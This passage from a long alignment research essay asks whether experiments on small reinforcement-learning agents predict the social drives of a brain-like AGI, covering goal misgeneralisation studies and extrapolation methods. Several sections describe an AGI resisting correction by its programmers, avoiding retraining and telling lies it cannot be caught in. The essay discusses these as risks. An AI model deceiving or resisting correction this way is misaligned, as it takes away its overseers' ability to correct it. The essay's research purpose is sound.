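4. So the loop will work well, and produce more and more impressive demonstrations, up to the level of capability at which a failure is irreversible.

Experiments with a PPO agent on a grid would not reveal this, because the agent has no representation of programmers. It also can't protect a goal from its own reward function, which Byrnes thinks people do regularly. Many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their brain's reward function would score the drug as good, but their value function scores the plan of taking it as bad, and they act on the value function. An opioid addict who takes naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect, in effect edits the reward function to match the value function. A model-free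 agent with the same reward function and a lever that dispensed the drug would eventually press the lever while exploring, and the lever's stored value would then rise with each dose. Foresight can therefore lead an agent to avoid a drug that a model-free agent with the same reward function would learn to seek. This ability helps people avoid addiction, but it would be a problem if an AGI used it to resist programmers who relied on the reward function to correct its goals.

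This argument gives reason to expect resistance only from an AGI that already wants something its programmers object to. If an AGI's drives had given it motives the programmers endorse while it was still weak, it would have little reason to deceive them. But that is a good answer only if the programmers can tell that the motives are right, and as with lying, they can't tell from good behaviour alone.

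### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Almost every reward function in the RL literature is behaviourist. Curiosity rewards are an exception and so, in his view, are human social drives. If a person realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment, the reward comes with the realisation, though nothing outside the person has changed. Pride, which involves imagining onlookers, works the same way. Byrnes would not be surprised if a person had 10,000 such moments a day.

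He illustrates the difference this makes with a story in which an all-powerful being offers him a button each day. Pressing it harms aliens he will never meet, and nobody will ever find out. On the first day, it would put a speck of dust in one alien's eye and spare 100,000 people from HIV, so he presses it. By the tenth day, it would vaporise a planet of billions in exchange for a cup of bubble tea, and he refuses. He thinks an AGI with a behaviourist reward function would learn to accept a similar series of undetectable temptations. He argues that pressing the button would still have a downside for him, because on his theory of social drives the mere thought of the victims, or of what his friends would say, can be punishing.

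If that is how the drives work, a simulation can test them only in an agent that has the relevant thoughts. A small agent on a grid never imagines what an absent companion would think of it, so Approval Reward in Byrnes's sense would hardly ever operate. A researcher could instead write a formula that, for example, gives a reward whenever the companion is in view and a variable called "opinion" is high. But that is a behaviourist reward, so the experiment would test a different drive from the one Byrnes proposes, and its result, good or bad, would be little evidence about his.

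However, even a small agent can have something like a relevant thought. Its world model could predict the companion's distress, and the reward function could use this prediction rather than the simulator's true state. Researchers could then check whether the prediction still responds when the companion is behind a wall, and whether the agent learns to avoid making the prediction. Byrnes thinks people do this. According to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, they constantly decide, mostly without being aware of it, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, based substantially on which feels better.

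A small network could show whether such avoidance develops, but not whether pride does, because pride needs a self-image and an imagined audience. The argument from thoughts is therefore a more serious obstacle to testing Approval Reward than to testing Sympathy Reward. This is unfortunate, because Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to keep Sympathy Reward in check.

### Other bodies, cultures and speeds

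Byrnes's warning about bodies, cultures and speeds is for people who reason from humans to AGI. He says elsewhere that if an AGI were like a human in every respect, we could look at how humans behave. Since it won't be, we need to understand how innate drives and life experience combine to produce human morality, and then work out what they would produce in the AGI. The same reasoning applies to predicting an AGI's behavior from simulated agents.

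Speed is the easiest of these differences to quantify. Suppose a person's approval arrives one second after the action that earned it, and the agent discounts rewards by γ = 0.99 per step. An agent that takes 10 steps a second values the approval at 0.99¹⁰, or 90% of its full worth. At 100 steps a second, it values the approval at 37%, and at 1,000, about 0.004%. The drive is the same in all three cases, but the fastest agent has almost no incentive to seek approval that arrives a second later. A programmer who notices the problem can fix it by discounting per second instead of per step.

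Differences in power are harder to correct for. In the *Notes*, Byrnes has a pessimist and an optimist argue about whether honesty would survive in a superintelligent AI. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes feels tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. The pessimist argues that a superintelligent AI could think of lies for which getting caught was not plausible at all, so nothing would stop it from telling them.

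The optimist replies that Byrnes worries about getting caught even in lies that the other person wouldn't much mind, yet readily annoys people by disagreeing with them in public. So his real motive seems to be pride in being honest and correct. People can even care how they would look to a cartoon character, who can't catch them. The pessimist doubts that such pride lasts unless people sometimes receive real approval and sometimes really get caught, and notes that people with unchecked power tend to start behaving badly. Byrnes himself thinks some virtuous motives do withstand an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they come about in a certain way.

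One advantage of simulations over observations of people is that a researcher can change an agent's speed, body and power. An agent could start as its companion's equal and then become ten times faster, or immune to retaliation. If it then stops helping its companion, its helpfulness depended on the balance of power, which gives the researcher a specific reason to worry about an AGI. If it keeps helping across the whole range of settings, that is mild evidence that its drive to help is robust to differences in power. Researchers can't vary human culture in the same way, because no grid world contains anything close to it.

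### Testing the real design in a closed world

Much of the case against transfer would disappear if the simulated agent had the same design as the AGI. Jacob Cannell, who writes about deep learning and the brain, made such a proposal in 2022. He expects AGI to grow out of deep learning and resemble the brain, and he wants to give it a version of human altruism. Designers would raise agents in closed simulated worlds that contain no information about computers or anything outside the simulation, and observe how the agents treat one another. They would then discard the designs that turned out badly, modify the others and repeat the process.

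Cannell's argument has three premises. First, the tests would use the architecture that the designers intend to deploy, so the designers would not have to reason from one kind of learner to another. Second, agents that don't know about an outside world have no reason to fake their behavior for observers there. Third, a failure inside the simulation harms nobody outside it, so the designers can allow many failures. If all three premises hold, trial and error can settle questions about social drives that Byrnes finds too tricky to think through.

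The argument supports testing a brain-like design, which nobody has yet. It supports today's simulations only to the extent that current algorithms resemble that design. The proposed tests are safe because the simulation is closed, but closing it also removes some of the situations that matter most. An agent raised in a simulated village without computers never gets the chance to edit its reward function or copy itself onto a server, so its good conduct there doesn't show what it would do if it had that chance.

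Repeating the test in the same simulated world doesn't solve this problem, because flawed designs that pass once will pass again for the same reason. Suppose that one design in a hundred is truly altruistic and always passes, while 5% of the others pass because the world never gives them a strong enough reason to betray a neighbour. About six designs in a hundred will then pass, and only one of those six will be truly altruistic, however often the test is repeated. A new world with stronger temptations might separate them. Byrnes hopes that such sandbox tests will provide additional evidence of safety, but he doubts that they would be enough, even together with tools for inspecting the network.

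### Do findings survive a change of scale?

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, argued in 2022 that larger AI systems would behave in qualitatively new ways, but that many findings from smaller ones would still hold. One of his examples of qualitative change is uranium, which does nothing special in small amounts but produces a nuclear reaction when a large amount is packed densely enough.

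One of Steinhardt's examples from AI is grokking. Networks trained on artificial logic and mathematics problems got every training problem right after 1,000 steps, but almost every new problem wrong. Their accuracy on new problems rose only after about 100,000 steps and was close to perfect by a million. Anyone who had stopped at 10,000 steps would have reported that these networks memorise and don't generalise. A researcher who stops training a sympathetic agent as soon as its reward levels off could make the same mistake. Steinhardt concluded that future systems would have strange failures that do not show up in current ones.

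Researchers later questioned some of the evidence for sudden changes. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported that Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made apparent leaps in language models' abilities disappear by using different metrics. To see how a metric can create a leap, suppose that a ten-word answer counts as correct only if every word is right. A model that gets each word right 80% of the time, independently of the others, scores 11%. At 90% per word it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%, so steady progress on single words looks like a sudden jump in the scores.

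Recording an agent's stored values as well as its choices helps with the problem of sudden changes in behaviour. In the example with the picture of a relieved face, the agent's choice switched all at once, but the stored value of looking at the picture had been rising with every look, so a researcher who recorded it would have expected the switch. These records would not reveal in advance a strategy that the agent had not yet considered.

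Steinhardt is optimistic because findings have often outlasted qualitative changes. In 2013, researchers discovered that tiny alterations to an image can make a network misclassify it. Networks have changed a great deal since then, but as far as he knew in 2022, they all had this weakness, and the same partial remedy worked for all of them. He also describes the phage group, biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria. Their work led to the discovery of restriction enzymes, which became the foundation of genetic engineering, even though many of their colleagues had thought viruses were too simple to reveal much about larger organisms.

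He is also fairly optimistic about out-of-distribution behaviour. On a scale from 0 (completely random) to 10 (exactly as intended), he puts neural networks at about 8, provided that the training data is reasonably diverse and the network does very well on it. He thinks a proficient network has only a few plausible generalisations available, so even weak hints can lead it to the right one. A grid with one companion and one red door does not provide diverse training data, and the agent that heads for the door has picked the wrong generalisation from a very small set of plausible ones.

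One objection to the biological examples is that bacteria and humans have common ancestors. Steinhardt grants that this matters, but replies that the phage group's success was far from obvious beforehand, and that people usually understand only in hindsight why a finding generalises. One unconvinced reader responded that the phage group already knew a lot about humans, whereas we are more like aliens who study *E. coli* to learn about the intelligent beings on Earth, and might conclude that those beings reproduce by splitting in two.

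Another difficulty is that Steinhardt's AI examples come mostly from networks that classify images or predict text. Byrnes accepts kind behaviour in today's language models as some evidence of real kindness, because training on human text makes them imitate people directly. The RL agents he has in mind would imitate the people they observe only if past rewards had led them to. On this view, large language models, though much more capable, can't replace small RL agents as evidence about brain-like AGI.

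Steinhardt agreed that nobody could rely on measurements of a deceptive AI much smarter than people, and said the task is to steer training so that such a system never arises. Experiments on weak learners therefore have a purpose even if Byrnes's debugging argument is right, because the steering has to happen while the learner is still weak.

### The extrapolator's circle

Scientists in other fields have long faced the same difficulty when they infer from animals to humans or from pilot projects to whole populations. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined how they handle it in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). According to Trott's review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, the simplest method, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest where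 we know least, since somebody who knows nothing about the target knows of no differences. Simple induction would therefore make it easy to extrapolate to a brain-like AGI because we know so little about one.

A careful researcher would first show that the model resembles the target in the respects that matter. But showing this requires knowing how the target works, and a researcher who already knows that doesn't need the model. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

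Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, describes three ways in which a model and its target can differ. They may have different amounts of some factor that changes the size of the effect. The factor may also have a different influence in each, or a causal pathway may exist in one and be absent from the other. In a simple linear case, the effect of a cause *X* on an outcome *Y* is

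$\frac{\Delta Y}{\Delta X} = b + gW$

where *W* is the amount of the factor and *g* is the strength of its influence. Let *X* be the strength of a sympathy drive, *Y* the frequency of helping, and *W* the depth of planning. Researchers could estimate *b* and *g* from shallow planners, then insert the AGI's much larger *W*. The result would be correct only if *g* were the same in the AGI, which they can't check without testing the AGI. In the example with the lever and the picture, extra planning made the agent more helpful at first and less helpful later. An estimate of *g* from shallow planners would therefore have had the wrong sign for deep ones.

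Steel's solution is a method called comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in the model step by step, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould, which cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a major cause of the disease. Deliberately exposing people would have been unethical.

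So researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat liver cells, the product then bound to DNA, and these cells had unusually many mutations of one type. The same mutations appeared in human cells in the laboratory. The researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without tracing the whole process in a living person.

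The same method can be applied to a sympathy drive. In the *Notes*, Byrnes lists three ingredients an AGI would need for human-like social drives: concepts of human emotions that the reward code can read, thoughts about people that use these concepts, and a reward that these thoughts trigger. The table adds learning and choice, which turn the reward into behaviour.

| Stage | Small simulated agent | Brain-like AGI | Difference |
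|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of another's distress | The researcher supplies a variable | The AGI learns the concept, and somebody has to find and label it | Large |
| Use of the concept | Automatic when the companion is in view | Depends on attention and on whom the AGI regards as a person | Large |
| Reward | A line of code reads the variable | Similar code could read the labelled concept | Small |
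| Learning | PPO or a similar rule changes the policy and values | An unknown rule, perhaps related to temporal-difference learning | Unknown |
| Choice | A few actions | Open-ended plans | Large |

Running thousands of agents to confirm that distress triggers punishment would waste effort, because the AGI could use nearly the same code at that stage. Experiments on attention, learned concepts and larger sets of plans would be more informative. Steel also recommends looking at late stages through which every effect must pass, since earlier differences that matter should show up there. In Byrnes's theory, the valence of a plan is such a stage. If a small and a large learner gave similar valences to helping, ignoring and looking away in the same scene, their earlier differences would matter little for the choice among those three plans. The comparison would still omit any plan that only the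 large learner could think of.

Khosrowi raises a more basic objection to relying on Steel's method. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and developed cancer, so the question was whether the exposure had caused the cancer. He calls this attributive extrapolation. Predictive extrapolation concerns an intervention that nobody has yet tried in the target, and he argues that numerical data from the target then can't show whether its mechanism is similar enough to the model's. Predictions about brain-like AGI are of this type, and their target doesn't exist. There is no equivalent of human cells in a dish, unless the brain can serve as one. In later work, Khosrowi distinguishes carrying a causal claim to a new population from extending a trend beyond the existing data. A forecast from small PPO agents to a brain-like AGI involves both, because the AGI would be larger and a different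 kind of learner.

Khosrowi suggests that economists may need qualitative evidence in such cases. AGI programmers would have a good source of it, because they will be able to read an AGI's reward function, learning rule and planning procedure before they run it at full strength. No such design is available for a human liver. From the AGI's design, programmers could work out which of their earlier simulations used a similar mechanism, but not what concepts the AGI would learn.

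### Do failures transfer better than successes?

Many people who put little trust in a good result from a simulation still take a bad one seriously. One reason is that a single failure refutes a claim of safety. Another is that if a weak agent can find a way to cheat its reward function, a strong agent should be able to find it too. Trott reasons similarly about aflatoxins. Rats exposed to them had fewer of the telltale DNA changes than humans did, so Trott suggests treating the effect in rats as a lower bound for the effect in people.

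However, the strong agent must also have a motive to cheat, and greater ability may remove that motive. Byrnes suggests making it rewarding in itself for an AGI to pay attention to people. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.1 for each step it attends to a companion, minus 1 if the companion is in distress. The agent can end the distress permanently, but this takes three steps of attention. If it helps and then keeps its companion company, its total reward over *N* steps is 0.1*N* − 3. If it ignores the companion, its total reward is zero.

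An agent that looks 10 steps ahead expects −2 from helping, so it ignores its companion. An agent that looks 50 steps ahead expects +2 and helps. A researcher who tested only the first agent would report that sympathy leads to neglect, which is false for the second.

If we add a second companion who is always cheerful, attending to this one earns 0.1*N*, which is more than the 0.1*N* − 3 for attending to the companion in distress, however far ahead the agent looks. The agent that looks 50 steps ahead will therefore leave the companion in distress as soon as it learns about the cheerful one.

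A researcher can distinguish these two failures by writing a helpful policy by hand and scoring it with the same reward function. In the world with one companion, the handwritten helper earns 2 over 50 steps and the neglectful agent earns 0, so the trained agent is missing reward that a better learner would probably find. With the cheerful companion present, the helper still earns 2 but the deserter earns 5, so the fault lies in the reward function and the failure is likely to transfer. The check also works for successes. If a trained agent helps and every selfish policy that researchers can write earns less, a stronger learner could gain by being selfish only if it found a strategy that none of them had thought of.

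The check is less reliable for learners that can protect their goals. People who refuse an addictive drug miss out on reward, possibly for life, without being poor learners. An AGI that had acquired the wrong goal might likewise see that further training would change that goal, and avoid the training. Like the short-sighted agent, it would earn less reward than it would by helping, but its greater foresight would make the failure last longer.

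## Experiments that repeat training with one algorithm

The easiest thing to predict from a simulation is the result of repeating it with only the random seed changed. If an agent with a sympathy drive helps its companion in one run and ignores it in the next, neither run is strong evidence of how a different learner would behave. The main experiments on this question gave PPO agents simpler goals than sympathy, such as reaching a coin.

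### A coin that never moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep RL agents. One of the environments was CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, against a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

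A success rate alone would not have shown this. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. Without that comparison, the agent might seem to want the coin but often fail to reach it. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They show one level in which the agent jumps against the right-hand wall for ever, with the coin in view behind it. A test of sympathy needs a similar baseline, because an agent that is indifferent to its companion will sometimes relieve it by accident.

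CoinRun results do predict what happens when the training is repeated. Langosco and colleagues reported the same behaviour across ten random seeds, and Armstrong's group independently trained an agent that also behaved this way. Ten matching results out of ten are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about a quarter of all seeds producing different behaviour. As with the conspicuous red door, the agreement may come only from a bias that all these PPO agents share.

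When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, far fewer agents ran past it in the test. Adam Shimi commented on an earlier write-up of the project, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), by jbkjr and Langosco. He read the graph as a fall to about a third and noticed that more agents died or got stuck. He guessed that these agents had learned that running right was not enough but were not yet competent at anything more complicated.

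It is a little surprising that 2% was enough, because an agent that ignores coins and misses about 45% of the moved ones, as the script did, would lose only 0.9% of its training reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies cases where such a small loss does not correct the agent. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could have got there. The paper proves that an agent can come close to the highest average reward and still misgeneralise, but that this cannot happen if training minimises the worst expected regret. In grid worlds, training with current methods that choose levels by regret produced more robust agents than training on ordinary random levels, although these methods did not always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

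The 2% figure doesn't apply even to the next environment in the same study, where the agent was a mouse in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and when it was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and the agents continued to rely on location until that region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the right-hand fifth of the level learned to fetch it from everywhere else too, as the website *coinrun videos* shows. So the same algorithm needed different amounts of variety in two simple games, and the amount measured in one would have been wrong for the other.

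Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's actor and critic separately. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and its estimates did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. But the actor had not learned the critic's goal. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far.

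PPO uses its critic only in training, but in Byrnes's architecture the critic also helps choose each action. If the CoinRun critic had done this too, the agent would presumably have stopped at the wall. So the same training run produced two wrong goals, and which one shows in the agent's behaviour depends on how it chooses actions. Researchers who want their results to be relevant to Byrnes's design should record the critic's value estimates as well as the agent's behaviour.

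### A hundred reruns of one maze

The third environment tested colour against shape. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. Both choices were consistent with the training, so the result seemed to be evidence about which features PPO agents attend to.

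The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* asked whether anyone could have predicted such goals, and guessed that training favors simpler ones. It suggested training a few hundred copies of a network to see how the solutions are distributed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) ran a similar experiment with the maze in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

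They started with the original code and found a flaw in it. The program shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, so each square in the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, line objects vanished about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. Some of the 89% may therefore come from trials in which the agent could see only the gem. There is other evidence for the preference for colour, though. In the 2021 write-up, agents trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

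Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze of 5 × 5 squares, with no dead ends and with objects in pure colours that the agent could always see in outline. A training run took 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could run more than 1,000 agents and 10 million test episodes. They trained the first 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which set both the starting weights and the training mazes. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 levels.

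The study measured competence as well as preference. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and a random agent took about 96, so it was easy to tell an agent with an odd goal from an incompetent one. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so the study counted 80% as a full preference.

Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study, though several navigated well and had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents took the line and many took the gem. A researcher who tested only one agent, with a green line, would have reported that PPO agents generalise by shape or by colour, depending on the seed.

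Computers store each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel and earn the full reward. On a black background, a red line does not appear in the green channel, so an agent that relies on green will go to the yellow gem, the only object visible in that channel. The apparent preference for colour over shape was partly an arbitrary choice between two channels.

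To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. About as many agents preferred green as red. An agent's preference for green over red accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line (*R*² = 0.56).

That does not explain all the results. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have also learned something about shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line, which is visible in only one channel, and expected no misgeneralisation. These agents still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers say they do not know why.

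The rare cases are more worrying for anyone who wants a safety case. In another experiment, 512 agents were trained to reach a white line, which shows in all three channels, and then faced 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one seed in 512 does this, a researcher who trains ten agents has a 98% chance of missing it, and one who trains a hundred has an 82% chance.

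The figure of 1 in 512 is rough, because a single case is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also searched for oddities with several outlier-detection tools after they had the data, and with 512 agents and 11 tests, something was likely to look unusual. One agent appeared to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, which they dismiss as almost surely a statistical accident.

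A brain-like AGI need not have three colour channels, so we can't infer anything about its behaviour from the particular preference. The dependence on chance is more likely to carry over, since other learners will also meet cues that always occur together, such as a companion's face and voice. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that repeating this experiment on frontier models would be infeasible. The builders of an AGI might likewise train it only once. Even if small simulations correctly showed that 95% of seeds turn out well, the builders would not know whether theirs was one of them.

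Researchers usually test drives to compare reward functions, and differences between seeds can mislead them here too. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithfulness, using three seeds for each, and measured what it calls behavioural dependence.

| Seed | Accuracy reward | Faithfulness reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.046 | +0.080 |
| 2 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| 3 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

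The faithfulness reward comes out 0.18 ahead with the second seed alone, but behind with the third alone. Yet every run showed a statistically significant effect against its own controls. That significance comes from testing one trained agent many times, so it can't show that another agent trained with the same reward would behave similarly. A comparison between agents with and without a sympathy drive has the same weakness if the researcher trains one agent of each kind and then runs thousands of episodes.

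### Training on one goal after another

A reader of the forum post suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how simple they are. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran a large-scale test of the effect of order. Their agents navigated mazes of 8 × 8 squares towards an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned a reward of +1, and every other step earned −0.1.

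Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. The researchers trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps of PPO, then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on a different red or black goal. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. For their modelling work, they added 190 agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, for a total of 298.

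Each test maze held two objects from a set of 24, which included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals. Every agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs, and the researchers counted how often it reached one object first, the other first, or neither.

Nothing in training required these choices to fit together. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young assigned each object a score *s* for each agent and assumed that

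$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$

Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, leaving out near-ties. So each agent had a fairly stable ranking of objects, even of objects it had never encountered in training. This percentage measures how coherent the agents were, not how well anyone could have predicted an agent's ranking from its training.

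The rankings depended on the whole training history. An agent that trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds at the end, although it had received no reward for either in 3 million steps. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained extra value, and the new feature of the second goal gained much less than it would have otherwise. For example, an agent that trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses developed an even stronger preference for red but only a weak one for crosses. When goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

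Most tests of innate drives train an untrained network with all its drives active. These tests leave out the history that a brain-like AGI would have if it learned for years while the influence of its drives varied.

### Predicting preferences from history

Brown and Young also built a model that takes an agent's training history and predicts its preferences, without looking inside the network. It reduces 4.8 million network parameters to ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. These numbers change during the simulated training in whatever direction would make the agent more likely to reach its goal. Without a second object in the maze, they approach the result of a simple rule:

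$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{T - \phi \cdot S w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi$

Here *w* is the list of ten numbers, and φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature. *T* is the goal's value at the end of training. The saliency matrix *S* lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. The rule is a projection, meaning it makes the smallest change to *w* that brings the goal's value to *T*.

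Suppose *T* is 4 and all the weights start at zero. Let *S* be the identity matrix, so that all features are equally salient and do not affect each other. An object's value is then the sum of the weights on its colour and shape. Training on a red cross raises its value from 0 to 4, split equally between the two features, so red and cross each have a weight of 2. If the next goal is a red ring, its value starts at 2 because the agent already values red. Training adds the remaining 2, again split equally, so red rises to 3 and ring to 1, while cross stays at 2.

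| Training history | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of a red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The agents in the last two rows value a red ring equally and would do equally well at the task they have just finished, but they choose differently when the colour changes. When offered a blue cross and a blue ring, the agent trained in two stages values the cross at 2 and the ring at 1, so by the formula for choices it picks the cross in 73% of the cases where it picks either. The agent trained only on the red ring values the cross at 0 and the ring at 2, so it picks the ring in 88% of such cases.

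The rule also reproduces the other observations. Training on the red ring first and the red cross second gives red 3, ring 2 and cross 1, so the order matters. If the two goals are a red cross and a blue ring, they share no features, so the second goal starts at zero and all four features end at 2, whichever goal came first.

If the rule held for social drives, the age at which a drive begins to matter could change what the agent cares about. Suppose an agent learns to approach a red food bowl, and only later gets a reward for approaching a companion who always wears red. With the same numbers as before, it ends up valuing red at 3, bowls at 2 and the companion's face at 1. If the companion then wears blue, the agent prefers a blue bowl to the companion. An agent that had the social reward from the start and never encountered the bowl would value the face at 2.

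The real agents did not treat all features alike. When Brown and Young fitted *S* to their data, they obtained a target value of about 1.4 and a salience for crosses roughly twice that for red. By these estimates, an agent that starts from zero and trains on a red cross assigns about two thirds of the value to the cross and one third to the colour. All 298 agents share the fitted model's 57 hyperparameters, 55 of which are in *S*.

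The full model, which was given both stages of training and their order, predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases when the researchers scored all three outcomes, and in 79.03% when they left out the outcome where the agent reached neither object. A version given only the last stage scored 77.28% and 71.69%, so information about the earlier stage improved the predictions. A version given both stages but not their order was almost as accurate as the full model, at 87.10% and 78.58%. Order matters in particular cases but accounts for little of the variation overall.

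The researchers calculated these percentages from the same data they used for fitting, but the average error was almost the same on held-out training histories. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the two-stage agents far better than chance. This is a small example of successful transfer from simple to more complicated training within the same algorithm.

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, and they argue that the many combinations of colours and shapes serve a similar purpose to reruns. This works for averages, since chance effects in one run will mostly cancel out over dozens of others. It works less well for the first stage, because the 96 two-stage agents are copies of only 12 originals. If the red-cross agent happened to learn to rely on shape, its eight descendants inherited that reliance, and the fitted salience of crosses may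 partly reflect it. Holding out a quarter of the histories doesn't fully remove the problem, because descendants of the same original can appear in both the fitted and held-out sets.

### Colour in two studies, shape in the third

Three studies used PPO to train agents in mazes. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents followed colour, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek reproduced this for the original pair of objects. But Brown and Young found that shape generally drove their agents' preferences more than colour did.

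| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares | 5 × 5 | 8 × 8 |
| Picture given to the agent | 64 × 64 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
| Side of one square | 2–3 pixels in the largest mazes | About 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Training goal | Yellow line | Mainly a yellow or white line | 12 objects: black, red or blue |
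| Network | IMPALA type, convolutional | IMPALA type, convolutional | A smaller standard convolutional design |
| Training | 200 million steps | 10 million steps | 3 million steps per stage |

Size may explain part of the difference from the first study, because two or three pixels are too few to show a recognisable shape, but it can't explain the difference from the second, where the outlines were clear. Brown and Young attribute their result to a known tendency of convolutional networks to classify by shape, but the other two studies also used convolutional networks. Other possible causes include the exact network, the length of training and the colours. Yellow fills two colour channels, whereas red and blue fill one each, so the agents could use different shortcuts. No study changed these factors one at a time, so the cause is still unknown.

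The question of whether agents prefer colour or shape may also be too coarse. In Brown and Young's data, the agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while the agent trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things. Red is more salient to this network than some shapes and less salient than others. A preference for colour is therefore not a property of PPO, and anyone who had used it to predict how a brain-like AGI would behave would have relied on a result that did not hold when the maze and objects changed.

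A more general finding still held in all three studies. Agents that had mastered their training went on to competently pursue some feature of the old goal, and which feature they pursued depended on details that their designers had not thought of as part of the goal. It is reasonable to expect the same of other learners whose training is consistent with more than one goal, but it is much harder to predict which feature a given learner will pursue.

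Brown and Young's model is the best attempt so far at this, and they are careful not to overstate how widely it applies. They tested one algorithm and one architecture, in one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training, and they assumed that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. That assumption would fail for a drive that depends on how features combine. For example, if someone feels sympathy for friends but not for enemies, the same sign of pain should count differently depending on who shows it.

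Even if the projection rule applied to a brain-like AGI, using it would require the AGI's own saliency matrix. Brown and Young estimated the matrix for their agents by training 298 of them and observing 27,600 choices by each. A matrix fitted to PPO agents would describe what is conspicuous to a small convolutional network, and there is no population of brain-like AGIs to estimate a new one from.

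## Experiments that change the learning algorithm

The maze and CoinRun agents all learned by PPO, so those experiments can't show how agents trained with another algorithm would have behaved given the same rewards. Researchers can test this more directly by changing the learning algorithm while keeping the reward function and environment fixed. The results can be hard to interpret, because a new algorithm often also gives the agent extra information or a different way of exploring, and either could explain the change in behaviour.

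### Prisoners who allow for each other's learning

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compared two learning rules in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents separately choose to cooperate or defect. The table shows what an agent receives.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1 | −3 |
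| Agent defects | 0 | −2 |

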